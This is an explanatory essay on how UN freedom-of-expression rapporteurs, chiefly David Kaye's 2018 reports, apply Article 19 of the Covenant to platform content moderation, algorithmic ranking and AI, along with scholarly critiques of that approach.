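# UN freedom-of-expression rapporteurs on artificial intelligence and content moderation

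## The rapporteurs' mandate and what Article 19 requires

The UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression is an unpaid, independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council, a Geneva-based body of 47 member States, appoints to report on that subject. Since 2018, the rapporteurs have written a series of reports on the companies that carry much of the world's speech and the software those companies run. This software includes automated moderation, which detects, removes, demotes or labels users' posts with or without a human check, and curation, which determines what each user sees by ranking and recommending content. More recently, the rapporteurs have also had to deal with generated output, meaning the text, images, audio or video that an AI system produces in answer to a request.

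The rapporteurs assess artificial intelligence and content moderation against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a 1966 treaty that binds the States that have ratified it. Its drafters were familiar with newspapers, broadcasters and censors. Lawyers have not yet settled how far Article 19 governs decisions made by software, or whether it covers text that no person composed.

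### The mandate and its holders

Special Rapporteurs are part of the UN's special procedures, a wider system of independent experts. GAO's *Independent Human Rights Experts*, a February 2025 review by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists 46 thematic mandates and 14 country mandates as of November 2024. The experts are not UN staff and may hold a mandate for no more than six years. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), the UN's permanent human rights staff, gives them administrative help, and the regular UN budget is meant to cover two ten-day country visits a year. Many also raise money from foundations, universities and governments.

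The UN Commission on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council later replaced, created the freedom of expression mandate on 5 March 1993, without a vote. Most of the founding resolution, *Right to freedom of opinion and expression* (1993), concerns the detention, harassment and intimidation of people who speak out, above all journalists. It contains nothing on private companies. Any basis in it for the later reports on platforms would be a broader request, near the end, for suggestions on how to protect the right "in all its manifestations".

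The freedom of expression mandate lapses unless the UN Human Rights Council renews it every three years. *UN Human Rights Council Secretariat Issues Call for Applications* (2026), by the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, lists the three-yearly renewals from 2008 to 2023, and the Council renewed the mandate again in March 2026. The article also describes how the post is filled. Candidates apply in writing, and a Consultative Group of five people, one from each of the UN's regional groups, interviews a shortlist and recommends names to the Council's President. The President proposes a candidate and must give reasons for departing from the Group's order of preference. The Council's member governments then approve the appointment, but they do not control what the rapporteur writes.

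David Kaye, an American law professor, held the mandate from 2014 to 2020. On Freedex, his mandate website, he paid tribute to three predecessors, the earliest being Abid Hussain of India. Irene Khan of Bangladesh, a former Secretary General of Amnesty International, took over on 1 August 2020, according to Thai Lawyers for Human Rights' *Irene Khan*, and gave the Council her final report in June 2026. The following month the Council appointed Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez of Mexico, as UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026) records. Maldonado is a lawyer who ran the Mexico and Central America office of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19. According to Infobae's *Designan a mexicano como nuevo relator especial de la ONU* (2026), he has spent his career denouncing violence against journalists, the impunity of those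 who attack them, censorship and digital surveillance. These concerns are close to those the Commission had in 1993.

### What a thematic report can and cannot do

A thematic report explains how Article 19 applies to a particular problem and makes recommendations. It is not legally binding. The Commission asked in 1993 for "recommendations" and "suggestions", and the UN Human Rights Council has never given the rapporteur power to issue anything stronger. When the Council renewed the mandate in *Freedom of opinion and expression* (2023), it urged States to cooperate and to "consider favourably" the rapporteur's requests for visits and for action on the recommendations. A government breaks no legal duty by leaving a report unread, although its treatment of someone's speech may breach the Covenant.

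A rapporteur does have standing. Besides writing reports, rapporteurs visit countries and send governments letters, known as communications, about alleged violations. ARTICLE 19's *UN*, a 2020 statement by the organisation and twelve allied groups welcoming Khan, credited the mandate with thousands of communications and 39 country visits since 1993, and with annual reports that had "set increasingly progressive international standards". These groups supported the mandate, and "set" overstates the rapporteur's role. A rapporteur proposes standards, which become standards only when a body with more authority, such as a court, a treaty body or the Council, adopts them.

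The 2026 renewal of the mandate slightly reduces the rapporteur's reporting. Under the 2023 renewal, the rapporteur reported every year to both the Human Rights Council and the UN General Assembly. The 2026 renewal keeps the yearly report to the Council but asks for General Assembly reports only at the eighty-second and eighty-third sessions, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-First Regular Session after Adopting 38 Resolutions* (2026). There is no report for the eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026.

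### Article 19, paragraph by paragraph

The standard guide to the article is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011). A general comment is the Committee's considered statement of what an article means. The Committee consists of eighteen independent experts whom the States parties elect to monitor the Covenant, and it is separate from the Human Rights Council, whose members are governments.

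Paragraph 1 protects the right to hold opinions without interference. The Covenant allows no exception to this right, and the Committee holds that suspending it can never be necessary, even in a state of emergency. A State may not criminalize holding an opinion, or harass or detain people for their actual or supposed opinions. The Committee also prohibits any effort to coerce someone into holding or giving up an opinion.

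Paragraph 2 protects freedom of expression in any medium and across borders, and the drafters defined it as the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of every kind. A ban on a book therefore interferes with the reader's freedom to receive as much as the author's freedom to impart. The Committee reads the paragraph broadly, to cover political argument, journalism, art, teaching, religious discourse and possibly commercial advertising, whether in speech, writing, sign language, images, dress or "electronic and internet-based modes of expression". It also covers deeply offensive expression, although a State may have grounds to restrict such expression. In 2020 the Council reaffirmed that people have the same right online as offline, which the organisation ARTICLE 19 welcomed.

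Paragraph 3 says when a State may restrict expression (never opinion). The conditions make up what lawyers call the three-part test, and a restriction has to meet all of them:

1. Legality. A law must provide for the restriction. The public must have access to the law, its wording must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it may not hand officials unfettered discretion. Custom and religious law do not count.
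2. Legitimate aim. The restriction must serve an aim on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. A State may not add to the list. Falsehood, for example, is not on it, so a government that wants to punish a false statement has to show what listed interest the statement damages.
3. Necessity and proportionality. The aim must actually require the restriction, which it does not if a milder measure would serve as well, and the damage to expression must not outweigh the good the restriction does.

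The State bears the burden of demonstrating the legal basis for any restriction it imposes. The Committee warns that freedom must remain the norm and restriction the exception. A State may never invoke paragraph 3 to silence people who advocate multi-party democracy or human rights.

An offline example shows how the conditions work. Suppose voting is voluntary in a country and its parliament, unhappy about low turnout, makes it an offence to hand out leaflets urging people not to vote. The police fine a woman for handing them out outside a market.

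The law meets the legality requirement because anyone can look it up and see which act it forbids. A ban on "material harmful to the election" would have failed, because nobody could tell in advance what it covered and each officer would decide for himself. The government argues that its aim is to protect the right to vote, which is a Covenant right under Article 25 and so belongs among the "rights of others". If its real purpose were higher turnout, it would have no listed aim. Even if its stated aim is accepted, the fine fails on necessity. The leaflet stops nobody from voting, since its readers can throw it away and go to the polls, and the government can print leaflets of its own. The Committee likewise says in its General Comment that States may protect voters from intimidation and coercion, but may not impede calls to boycott a non-compulsory vote.

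A landlord who tells his tenants that he will evict any of them who votes is also speaking about an election. But a narrowly drawn law against such threats would very probably pass the Article 19 test, because the threat takes away the tenants' free choice. The subject and medium are the same as in the previous example, and the result differs because of what the words do to the people who hear them. Software applying the test would have to assess that effect.

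Article 20(2) of the Covenant also requires States to outlaw advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Any such prohibition must meet the conditions of Article 19(3), as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes in its summary of General Comment 34. The Rabat threshold test, part of a UN-sponsored plan of action from 2012, provides six factors for deciding when hateful speech amounts to incitement.

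### Companies and the UN Guiding Principles

This section has so far discussed only States, because only States can join the Covenant. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI cannot, so a platform does not violate Article 19 when it deletes a lawful post on its own initiative, just as a newspaper does not violate it by declining to print a letter.

According to the Human Rights Committee, a State must also protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of opinion and expression, but only so far as these rights are "amenable to application between private persons or entities". That qualification leaves considerable room to argue about how much a State must do to shield a user from a platform. The platform's owners and other users also have rights, so a State must justify any law that forces a company to carry or remove speech.

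The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011, fill part of the gap by addressing companies directly. Under the Principles, a company should respect human rights wherever it operates, whether or not local law requires it to. It should also carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for its effects on those rights. For example, before switching on a new filter, a platform could study whose posts the filter is likely to remove by mistake.

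The Guiding Principles use the word "should" throughout. They are not a treaty, and no international court hears complaints under them. The Human Rights Council's follow-up is mild. In July 2026, UN Geneva reports, the Council asked for a yearly consultation on how States and others are putting the Principles into practice, and extended its working group on business for three years. The Principles also leave open how a company should apply a test that States wrote for themselves. Terms of service are not law, and no parliament debated them. Companies' usual reasons for removing posts, such as keeping advertisers happy, are not among those listed in Article 19(3). Since 2018, much of the rapporteurs' work has been to adapt the test for bodies that were never meant to apply it.

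### Which texts carry most weight

The UN texts on AI and speech differ a good deal in legal force, but they all use the same vocabulary, so a rapporteur's recommendation is easy to quote as though it were law.

| Text | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| The Covenant | States, by treaty | Binds every State that has ratified it |
| General Comment | The Human Rights Committee | Authoritative reading of the treaty; creates no new duties |
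| Council resolution | Governments sitting on the Council | Political commitment, without binding force |
| Special Rapporteur's report | One independent expert | Legal argument and recommendations |
| OHCHR guidance | The UN's human rights staff | Advice |

General Comment 34 is an authoritative interpretation of the Covenant, but only the Covenant itself is binding on the more than 165 countries that are party to it. Even specialists blur this distinction. *UN Human Rights Committee* (2011), by the legal advocacy group Open Society Justice Initiative, describes the General Comment as both authoritative and binding on those countries. A State may dispute the Committee's interpretation, but it will need a better one, because the Committee also uses its interpretations to judge complaints from individuals.

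Resolutions show what governments are willing to say together. The Human Rights Council adopted its latest resolution on freedom of expression in July 2026 without a vote. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026), governments agreed that nobody should develop or use AI applications that cannot operate consistently with international human rights law. They also urged platforms and AI developers to carry out human rights due diligence and to be more open about content moderation and automated decisions. Rapporteurs had been asking for both since 2018, so these expert recommendations now appear in a Council resolution.

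The climb may not change anything for users. Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026), from a Geneva think tank, criticises the sponsors of resolutions for competing for "strong language", mostly without a plan for putting it into practice at home. The 2026 resolution lends this criticism some support, since its main concrete step on AI is to commission an OHCHR study of emerging threats to free expression, including the misuse of AI. A separate resolution asks OHCHR for a study on AI and disinformation. Both studies are due at the Council's sixty-seventh session, which on the usual calendar falls in early 2028.

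The order of the last two rows is the most debatable. A rapporteur's mandate covers only this right, and a rapporteur argues from Article 19 at length, while OHCHR covers all human rights and mostly applies others' interpretations. But OHCHR speaks for an institution, while a rapporteur speaks only as an individual. Governments may well give more weight to a study the Council requested than to a report they did not ask for.

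### Three questions to keep apart

Debates about AI and free expression tend to run together three questions on which Article 19 bears quite differently.

1. Is removing a post by software a restriction? A person has written something, and it has gone, so expression is plainly at stake. If a State ordered the removal, the three-part test applies in full, whether a clerk or a classifier carried out the order. If the company acted alone, the Guiding Principles apply and the treaty reaches the case only through the State's duty to protect. The difficulty peculiar to software is whether it can weigh necessity and proportionality at all, given how much in the leaflet case hung on context.

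2. Is ranking by software an interference? Here nothing disappears. The post stays up and perhaps nobody sees it. One can say that this defeats the right to impart and the audience's right to receive, and that a feed designed to steer people's views touches the absolute right to hold opinions. One can also say that nobody has a right to an audience, and that any order, including a purely chronological one, puts something last. General Comment 34, which the Committee finished in 2011, does not deal with the point.

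3. Is what an AI system generates protected expression? With a removed post there is at least a speaker. A chatbot's answer may have none, and whether anything other than a human being can hold Covenant rights is a dispute of its own. But paragraph 2 also protects seeking and receiving, and the person who typed the question was doing both. A State that blocks the answer may therefore owe that person a justification under Article 19(3), even if the machine has no rights whatever.

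## Kaye's April 2018 report: human rights law as the platforms' rulebook

In April 2018 David Kaye proposed that social media companies hold their own speech rules to the standard that Article 19 sets for States. The proposal appeared in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), UN document A/HRC/38/35, which the Human Rights Council considered that June. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2018) noted that no earlier UN report had examined the regulation of what users post online.

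Kaye visited the headquarters of Facebook, GitHub, Google, Reddit and Twitter, and received 50 written submissions, only one of them from a company. He concluded that the platforms had created their own "platform law", under which users could seldom predict a decision, learn the reason for it or get it reversed.

### Removal without a court

Governments prompt some of the removals that look like a platform's own choice. Germany's 2017 network enforcement law required large platforms to remove content that broke specified local laws within very short deadlines or face substantial penalties. Kenya's election guidelines of the same year gave platforms 24 hours to take down accounts spreading "undesirable political contents". A company that risks a fine for leaving a post up, but no penalty for taking it down, has a strong incentive to delete lawful posts too, without a judge reviewing them first.

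Other governments work through the platform's own rules. The European Union's Internet Referral Unit flags terrorist content to companies, which can then delete it under their terms of service. Kaye points out that a removal on legal grounds generally applies only in the country that asked for it, while a removal under the terms of service generally applies worldwide. Companies did not regularly report requests made under their terms of service. Israel and Facebook did not disclose the terms of their cooperation either, though Israel's justice minister claimed that Facebook had granted nearly all the government's requests to remove "incitement" between June and September 2016.

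Vague company rules make this kind of pressure easier to apply. If a platform bans "extremism" without defining it, a ministry can argue that a critic's post qualifies. Baidu, the Chinese search company, reserved the right to delete content "for any reason", and Twitter's terms let it suspend an account for no reason. Kaye's recommendations to states and to companies therefore complement each other. He says states should restrict content only through an order from an independent court, and should stop delegating decisions about what is lawful to companies. He says companies should adopt rules that are harder for governments to exploit.

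Kaye thought that public institutions should generally decide complex questions of fact and law, because companies lack due process and act mainly from economic motives. Yet he also wanted companies to use a test that courts find hard to apply. He argued that companies were already making these decisions and would keep using worse standards unless someone gave them better ones.

### Carrying the test over

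Kaye recommended that companies write into their terms of service the same standards of legality, necessity and legitimacy that bind States, an approach he called "human rights by default".

Kaye aptly put "legality" in quotation marks when he applied it to companies, since a company can make its rules clear and public but cannot pass a law. He asked for rules that let users predict with reasonable certainty what would violate them, backed by enforcement data and examples from real cases. Susan Benesch's *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020) goes further and argues that a company's rules can themselves count as "provided by law", because the Human Rights Committee accepts a norm as law if it is precise and public. That reads too much into the Committee's words. A norm must be precise and public to be law, but it does not follow that every precise and public norm, such as a bus company's clear,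 published luggage policy, is law.

Necessity and proportionality are easier to apply to platforms, because a platform has a wider choice of mild measures than a State. It can attach a warning to a post, restrict it to adults, cut off its advertising income, show it to fewer people or limit how often users forward it. Kaye wanted companies to explain when they use these measures, and to publish data detailed enough for outsiders to judge whether the companies keep restrictions narrow. According to Benesch, Evelyn Aswad, a law professor who once ran a human rights programme at the US State Department, argues that the same condition also requires a company that bans users to find out whether the bans achieve their aim or merely move the harmful speech to smaller platforms.

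Kaye said much less about legitimate aims. He gave legality, necessity and discrimination a paragraph each, and in the last he urged companies to consult communities that have historically suffered censorship. He gave legitimacy no paragraph, but he did say that human rights law would not require a company to carry expression that undermines other people's rights or a State's ability to protect security and public order. He did not explain whether a company may pursue those aims on its own judgment or remove a post for a reason that Article 19(3) does not list, and much of the later criticism starts from this omission.

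### One rule rewritten

In 2018 Twitter prohibited "behavior that incites fear about a protected group". Kaye singled out this rule as a subjective and unstable basis for moderation. The rule leaves unclear whose fear counts, and whether "incites" refers to the author's purpose or the reader's reaction. An accurate news report about a bombing might violate it. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told the US Congress that year that a person who sat down with a cup of coffee to read the company's rules would not be able to understand them.

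Kaye offered no redraft. One that met his standard might run as follows:

> Do not claim that people are violent, criminal or diseased because of their race, ethnicity, religion, caste, sex, sexual orientation or disability. This rule covers claims about a whole group or most of its members. It does not cover reports of what a particular person did, criticism of a belief, institution or policy, or posts that quote such a claim to dispute it. We will label the first post that breaks this rule and tell you which words broke it. We will remove any later posts that break it.

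This wording prohibits "Most members of that church are child abusers". It allows "A priest of that church was convicted of abuse yesterday" and "That church should lose its licence to run schools", although someone could have reported all three statements for inciting fear. "Keep your children away from those people" is still hard to judge because it hints at the accusation without making it. No wording will remove every such case, so Kaye also wanted companies to publish a form of "case law" showing how they had decided earlier ones.

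The redraft addresses only legality. A rude generalisation about a church falls well short of incitement under Article 20(2), and a State that punished people for it would probably fail the necessity test.

Precise rules do no good, either, if users never see them. Benesch cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that Facebook's public rules prohibited hate speech against groups such as women and Black people, while its internal rules made an exception for "subsets" such as female drivers or Black drivers. The instruction was clear to moderators, but no user could have guessed it. Companies say that publishing their manuals would help people evade the rules. Benesch replies that every law draws a line, that people may do what falls on the permitted side, and that a company unhappy with the result should move the line.

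### Automation and compulsory filters

The redraft exempts a post that quotes a hateful claim in order to dispute it. Kaye doubted that software could reliably recognise such posts. He was less critical of some other automated tools, such as hash matching, which turns a known image into a short digital fingerprint and compares new uploads with a stored list. Companies use it widely against images of child sexual abuse, which are unlawful whoever posts them. But it cannot distinguish an execution video posted as propaganda from the same video posted as evidence of a war crime, because the fingerprint is the same.

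Mistakes about context can remove evidence of human rights abuses. The Syrian Archive, a project that documents such abuses, had collected 1.7 million videos by 2020, and Benesch reports that YouTube had taken down more than 340,000 of them, a fifth of the total. She does not say how many of those removals were automated. Only the person who posted a video could appeal, and some of those people were in prison or dead.

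In paragraph 56 Kaye accepted automation as a consequence of scale but warned that software has difficulty with context and with differences in meaning between languages and cultures. He also warned that tools reflecting the assumptions of a company's home country risk serious discrimination against users elsewhere. As a minimum, he wanted companies to have these tools "rigorously audited" and to develop them with broad input from users and civil society. He also called for professional human reviewers with linguistic and cultural expertise in every market. He did not say who should do the auditing or how many errors would be too many, so a company could formally comply with a lenient auditor and an inaccurate filter. His report on artificial intelligence four months later developed the subject further.

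Kaye was much firmer with States. In paragraph 67, he told them not to adopt laws or arrangements that would require "proactive" monitoring or filtering of content, because such a duty is inconsistent with privacy and likely to amount to censorship before publication. A filter has to inspect everyone's posts to find the few it is meant to block. People who read a post before a platform deletes it can argue about the deletion, but the public does not know about a post that a filter stops at upload.

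These proposals were under consideration in 2018. The European Commission had recommended legal duties to monitor and filter illegal content, a draft EU copyright directive took a similar approach, and the British government had reportedly developed a tool to catch terrorist material at upload. Kaye's word "arrangements" covers informal deals as well as statutes. But paragraph 67 makes no exceptions, so as worded it would also rule out a law requiring hash matching for child abuse images. That is hard to defend, since Kaye thought the technique was well suited to such images.

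Kaye's position is not settled law either. In October 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that European law permits filters in certain cases and may require them. The American Convention on Human Rights, the main regional treaty in the Americas, forbids prior restraint. In *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation*, Brenda Dvoskin (2019) concluded from this conflict that Article 19 is compatible with both approaches. She may be right, but a disagreement between two regional systems cannot establish what the Covenant permits. In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, Douek (2021) found no authoritative ruling on upload filters under the Covenant, only the reports of experts such as Kaye. Governments that want to impose filters therefore have to answer his argument, but he cannot tell them that a court or the Human Rights Committee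 has accepted it.

### Notice, appeal and transparency

At the time of the report, Facebook and Instagram allowed appeals only against account suspensions, and very few companies let users contest removals except in copyright cases. Companies' notices to users typically stated the action taken and a generic reason. Kaye observed that this favoured people who complain about posts over people who write them.

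Kaye asked platforms to give users enough information to challenge a decision, a robust appeal, and a remedy that fits the harm. Restoring a post or account is sometimes not enough, as when a platform suspends an organiser's account during a protest and reinstates it a week later, after the protest has ended. His proposed remedies therefore ranged from reinstatement and an acknowledgement of the mistake to financial settlements.

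Kaye expected companies to object that they could not afford an appeal against every decision. He preferred an independent "social media council", modelled on the councils that hear complaints against newspapers. It would take selected complaints from across the industry and invite public comment on recurring problems. Facebook announced its own Oversight Board later that year, but it covered only one company. Kaye thought legislatures and courts might have to intervene if voluntary schemes failed to provide remedies.

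Kaye found that companies published counts of governments' demands but disclosed very little about removals under their own rules. He wanted them to show how software, human moderators and users' complaints each contributed to those removals. He also asked them to explain how they rank posts and to give every user a real way to opt out of curation. Facebook let people view their feed in chronological order, but warned that the feed would "eventually" go back to the default.

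### Whose aims?

Douek argues that even a company acting in good faith is badly placed to judge the aims listed in Article 19(3). It has no democratic mandate to decide what public order requires, and it cannot see what a post does to someone's reputation away from the platform. On morals, she cites a Facebook executive's account of a woman in India who reported a photograph of herself in a swimming pool with a man, both fully clothed. A moderator in California would probably have seen nothing wrong with the photograph, but someone had sent it to her family and employer to harass her.

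Companies also remove content for reasons that are not on the list. Facebook removed 35.7 million pieces of content for adult nudity in the second quarter of 2020. Human rights law would protect most such material, like most spam, from restriction by a State. A platform that had to carry all of it would be a different service and perhaps an unusable one.

Aswad raised a related doubt about whether businesses that put profit first can be expected to serve public aims. Benesch answers that law and public pressure have already made other industries pollute less, stop employing children and build safer cars. She then considers which aims on the list a company could properly adopt.

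| Aim in Article 19(3) | Benesch's view of a company's role |
|---|---|
| National security | None of its own; it should obey legitimate State orders and resist spurious ones |
| Public order | It may act to prevent severe disruption, such as mass violence |
| Public morals | It may adjust its rules to local norms, with advice from non-government councils, within human rights law |
| Rights and reputations of others | It may act, but the category needs limits, or it would cover every insult |
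| Public health | It may act, for example against dangerous disinformation in a pandemic |

This answers a good part of the objection. When someone publishes a woman's home address and invites strangers to visit, the platform knows whose rights are at stake and can act sooner than any court. The objection still holds for national security, and Kaye himself wrote in 2019 that companies are not in a government's position to assess such threats. It also holds for spam, nudity and much of moderators' other daily work. Benesch does not settle how to judge a company that acts for several reasons when only some of them are on the list.

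Kaye later proposed, in a passage Douek quotes, that a company whose rules differ from international standards should explain the difference in advance. This is sensible, but much weaker than his 2018 claim that human rights law is "the authoritative global standard" for expression on platforms. A company that may depart from a standard by giving reasons is not bound by it in the way a State is.

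### Does anything oblige a company to try?

The usual basis given for using human rights law as the platforms' rulebook is the UN Guiding Principles. Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, argues, partly on historical grounds, that the principles don't call for this. A 2003 UN draft would have given companies the same general human rights obligations as States, but business and several governments opposed it, and the Commission on Human Rights declined to endorse it. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who went on to write the Guiding Principles, deliberately separated companies' responsibilities from those of States. Companies were to read the treaties as a catalogue of rights that people hold, and to avoid infringing those rights.

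Her example is Nike, whose overseas suppliers used child labour. Children have a right not to be exploited, regardless of who owns the factory. But international law recognises no right to speak on someone else's private platform without being subject to its editorial policy, so a platform does not infringe a right by deleting a post. The Guiding Principles cover every business, so if deleting a post did infringe a right, a newspaper or a hotel chain would also have to host whatever speech a State must tolerate.

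Defenders point to Principle 14, which allows the means of respecting rights to vary with a company's size and circumstances. In *International Human Rights Law, Social Media, & Content Moderation*, Stanford Law School's record of a talk, Aswad applies her argument to the largest social media platforms. Dvoskin replies that under Principle 14, the resources a company should devote to respecting rights may vary, but the rights stay the same for everyone.

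Dvoskin's reading of the Guiding Principles' text is the stronger one. This does only limited damage to Kaye's case, because he acknowledged that the Principles do not bind anyone and based his argument on the companies' enormous role in public life. Practice has also moved towards his position. Stefania Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, describes human rights law as a relevant framework for relations between individuals and businesses, and treats the 2018 report as a turning point. Dvoskin accepts that the new reading may serve worthy ends. But its supporters should present it as a proposal, not as a duty that governments agreed to in 2011.

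### One test and a million decisions a day

Article 19 protects "everyone", and the cases under it mostly concern one person and often one utterance. According to Benesch, Facebook alone was restricting more than a million pieces of content a day in 2020, excluding spam. If 99 per cent of those decisions were right, it would still make more than 10,000 mistakes a day, and a panel that corrected a hundred a day would need over three months to correct one day's mistakes.

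Douek concludes that the important decision comes earlier, when a company chooses which kind of error it prefers. A company could halve wrongful removals by setting its software to remove a post only when very confident, but more threats would then stay up. Removing a particular harmless post is never necessary, so asking whether it was necessary does not help an engineer choose the setting. Douek says human rights law does not yet have the tools for this choice. She thinks acknowledging from the start that a system will make errors often leads to fewer of them.

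The objection is strong against any promise of individual justice for every user, but weaker against the test itself, which has never applied only to individual cases. As Kaye summarised the law, a State must demonstrate necessity both when it adopts restrictive legislation and when it restricts a specific piece of expression. Choosing a filter's setting resembles adopting legislation. One can ask whether another setting, or a label instead of removal, would protect people equally well while restricting less speech. Kaye called for this kind of inquiry when he asked for human rights assessments during the development of automation, and only figures for the whole system can meet Aswad's demand for evidence that a measure works.

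The test does not specify how many wrongful removals a company should accept to take down one more credible threat. Legislators face the same difficulty, but voters can remove them from office.

### Legitimacy without constraint

Douek suspects that companies took up human rights language so readily because it would require little of them. She calls the danger "bluewashing", in which a firm associates itself with the UN, whose flag is blue, but changes nothing of substance. The Global Network Initiative, which technology companies and civil society groups formed in 2008 after scandals over Yahoo's and Google's conduct in China, is a precedent. Its checks on members failed to reveal how much user data many of them were sharing with the US government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, resigned. Douek also cites researchers who watched Facebook's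 staff write rules after the company had tied those rules to human rights. The researchers did not see the staff refer to any concrete human rights norm.

Douek uses Holocaust denial as a test case. The Human Rights Committee upheld a French conviction for it in 1996, but said in 2011 that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. Aswad had argued that Facebook could cite this body of law to justify leaving such posts up. Facebook banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, after years of public criticism and a campaign that made its removal a key demand. Douek argues that human rights law neither prevented the ban nor gave the company clear guidance, though she does not claim that the ban was wrong.

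Kaye answers the charge of vagueness by saying that companies can draw on plenty of case law from regional courts, national courts in democracies and UN bodies. Aswad would use only UN instruments and leave out the regional courts. She also argues that obligations do not become uncertain because States fail to honour them. She is right, but the two leading advocates still disagree about which law a platform should follow, and the choice could determine how upload filters are judged.

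Dvoskin thinks the movement benefits from the confusion. If critics say human rights law is too vague, the movement's supporters point to the case law. If critics say the case law contradicts itself or does not suit companies, supporters reply that companies need only apply the general test. In 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's ban on blackface, though it said human rights law would not let a State impose a general ban. Dvoskin worries more about who decides, because experts who present a policy choice as a finding of law make it look as though the public has already been consulted.

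Barrie Sander supports a human rights approach in *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* (2020), but warns that platforms may use human rights language to pass off minor reforms as major ones. Aswad expects that if companies produce the "case law" Kaye asked for, it might in turn shape how lawyers read the Covenant itself.

The critics are mostly right about substance, because on a hard question about which speech should stay up, a company can usually reach the answer it wanted and describe it in the language of Article 19. They are less convincing about procedure, because an outsider can check whether a rule was public, whether the notice named it and whether anyone heard the appeal. Douek objects that many legal systems require the same things, so human rights law adds nothing special, but it does give companies an argument against government pressure. In 2020 Thailand ordered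 Facebook to block a group of a million members that criticised the king. Facebook blocked it, but invoked human rights law when it announced that it would challenge the order. Its own community standards would have been a much weaker basis for objecting, since Thailand had never agreed to them. Douek herself counts this usefulness against governments among the strongest arguments on Kaye's side.

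## Kaye's August 2018 report on artificial intelligence

Kaye's April report gave automation only a few paragraphs. Four months later he devoted a whole report to it, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2018), UN document A/73/348. He wrote it for the UN General Assembly and asked readers to treat it as a companion to the April report. It is dated 29 August 2018 but became public only in October, according to *UN Special Rapporteur analyses AI’s impact on human rights* (2018), an article by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. When Kaye presented the report that month, he wanted to "demystify" the technology, as UN News' *In a ‘difficult year’ for freedom of expression* (2018) put it.

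Kaye called his recommendations preliminary. He applied Article 19 in some detail to software that ranks and removes what people write. He mentioned software that generates text, a marginal case in 2018, only in passing.

### A tool that people direct

Kaye thought "artificial intelligence" a misleading term because it suggests that machines work by the same concepts and rules as human minds. He wrote in paragraph 3 that they cannot. He used the term as shorthand for a collection of techniques that let computers take over particular tasks. In paragraph 4 he wrote that general AI, which would match people across many fields, was in the distant future. For the foreseeable future he expected only "narrow" AI, which performs a programmed task in one field. His examples include online translation, search engines, self-driving cars and customer service chatbots.

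Kaye describes people as involved at every stage of an AI system. They set its objective, choose and label the data, and decide how far its results replace their own judgment. "Humans always determine the application and use of AI outputs", he writes. This matters legally because, if he is right, a person or company is always answerable for what the software does. Kaye made the same point in *Safeguarding human rights in the age of AI*, an interview on the website of the telecoms company Orange, where he called AI "just like any other tool".

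In paragraphs 6 to 8, Kaye writes that automation can reduce prejudice. For example, a border system that flags travellers by criminal record or visa status relies less on an officer's impression of their faces. But the records may themselves reflect bias, and officials who trust the system may stop looking for it. Machine-learning systems can also reach conclusions that their programmers did not foresee. In paragraph 8 Kaye describes humans as "progressively excluded" from defining a system's objectives and outputs, which is hard to reconcile with the "always" of paragraph 4. The two statements can both hold with regard to responsibility, since a company that releases an unpredictable system has still chosen to release it. It is much harder to maintain that the company intended whatever the system then produced.

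The category of narrow AI is less useful now than it was in 2018. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that people who talk about AI now often think first of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answer questions on almost any subject.

### Ranking, removal and targeting

Paragraphs 9 to 18 describe three uses of AI that worried Kaye. The first is display and personalisation. Platforms feed browsing histories, demographic data and analyses of a text's tone into models that select and rank the posts each user sees. He grants that this helps people find timely material, and in more languages, but he is concerned about what the models optimise. Ranking posts by clicks and comments tends to promote inflammatory material and push down independent publishers with few readers, which keeps their audiences small. People who understand the system can exploit it with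 popular hashtags or automated accounts. Some platforms said in 2018 that they would shift their focus from engagement towards quality, but they published too little for outsiders to check whether anything had changed.

The moderation tools ranged from spam detection and fingerprint matching to keyword filters and programs that assess the language of a post. Kaye could not establish how often they acted without a human check. In paragraph 14, he repeats some platforms' public claim that their software was more accurate than human moderators, but gives no figures for or against it.

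Kaye's most concrete example of an error is DeepText, an Instagram tool meant to identify toxic comments. According to paragraph 15, it classed the word "Mexican" as a slur because its data associated the word with "illegal". He cites one magazine article and does not say how many comments the tool blocked, so the example shows how such a mistake can arise but not how common it was.

ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 programming tutorial, reproduces the mechanism independently of Instagram. It uses standard word embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated from a huge quantity of web text so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. The tutorial trains a simple classifier on lists of positive and negative words, then uses it to score other words by their embeddings. The classifier correctly labelled 95 per cent of the opinion words it had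 not been trained on. It also gave "Let's go get Italian food" a score of 2.04 and the same sentence about Mexican food a score of 0.39.

That score is still slightly positive, so the error is milder than treating the word as a slur. But nobody had designed the program to rate Mexican food lower, and its accuracy figure did not reveal the error. Adding 800 neutral words to the training examples hardly changed the results. This supports Kaye's advice in paragraph 52 to correct the underlying data and keep monitoring a system's results for discrimination.

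Kaye discusses profiling and targeting last. Companies infer facts that people never gave them, such as their health or sexual orientation, and advertisers use the resulting profiles to reach selected individuals. Kaye cites job and housing advertisements that excluded older workers, women or ethnic minorities. People who never see such advertisements do not know to complain about them. Political advertisers can also show each voter a different message, so voters have less of a common debate.

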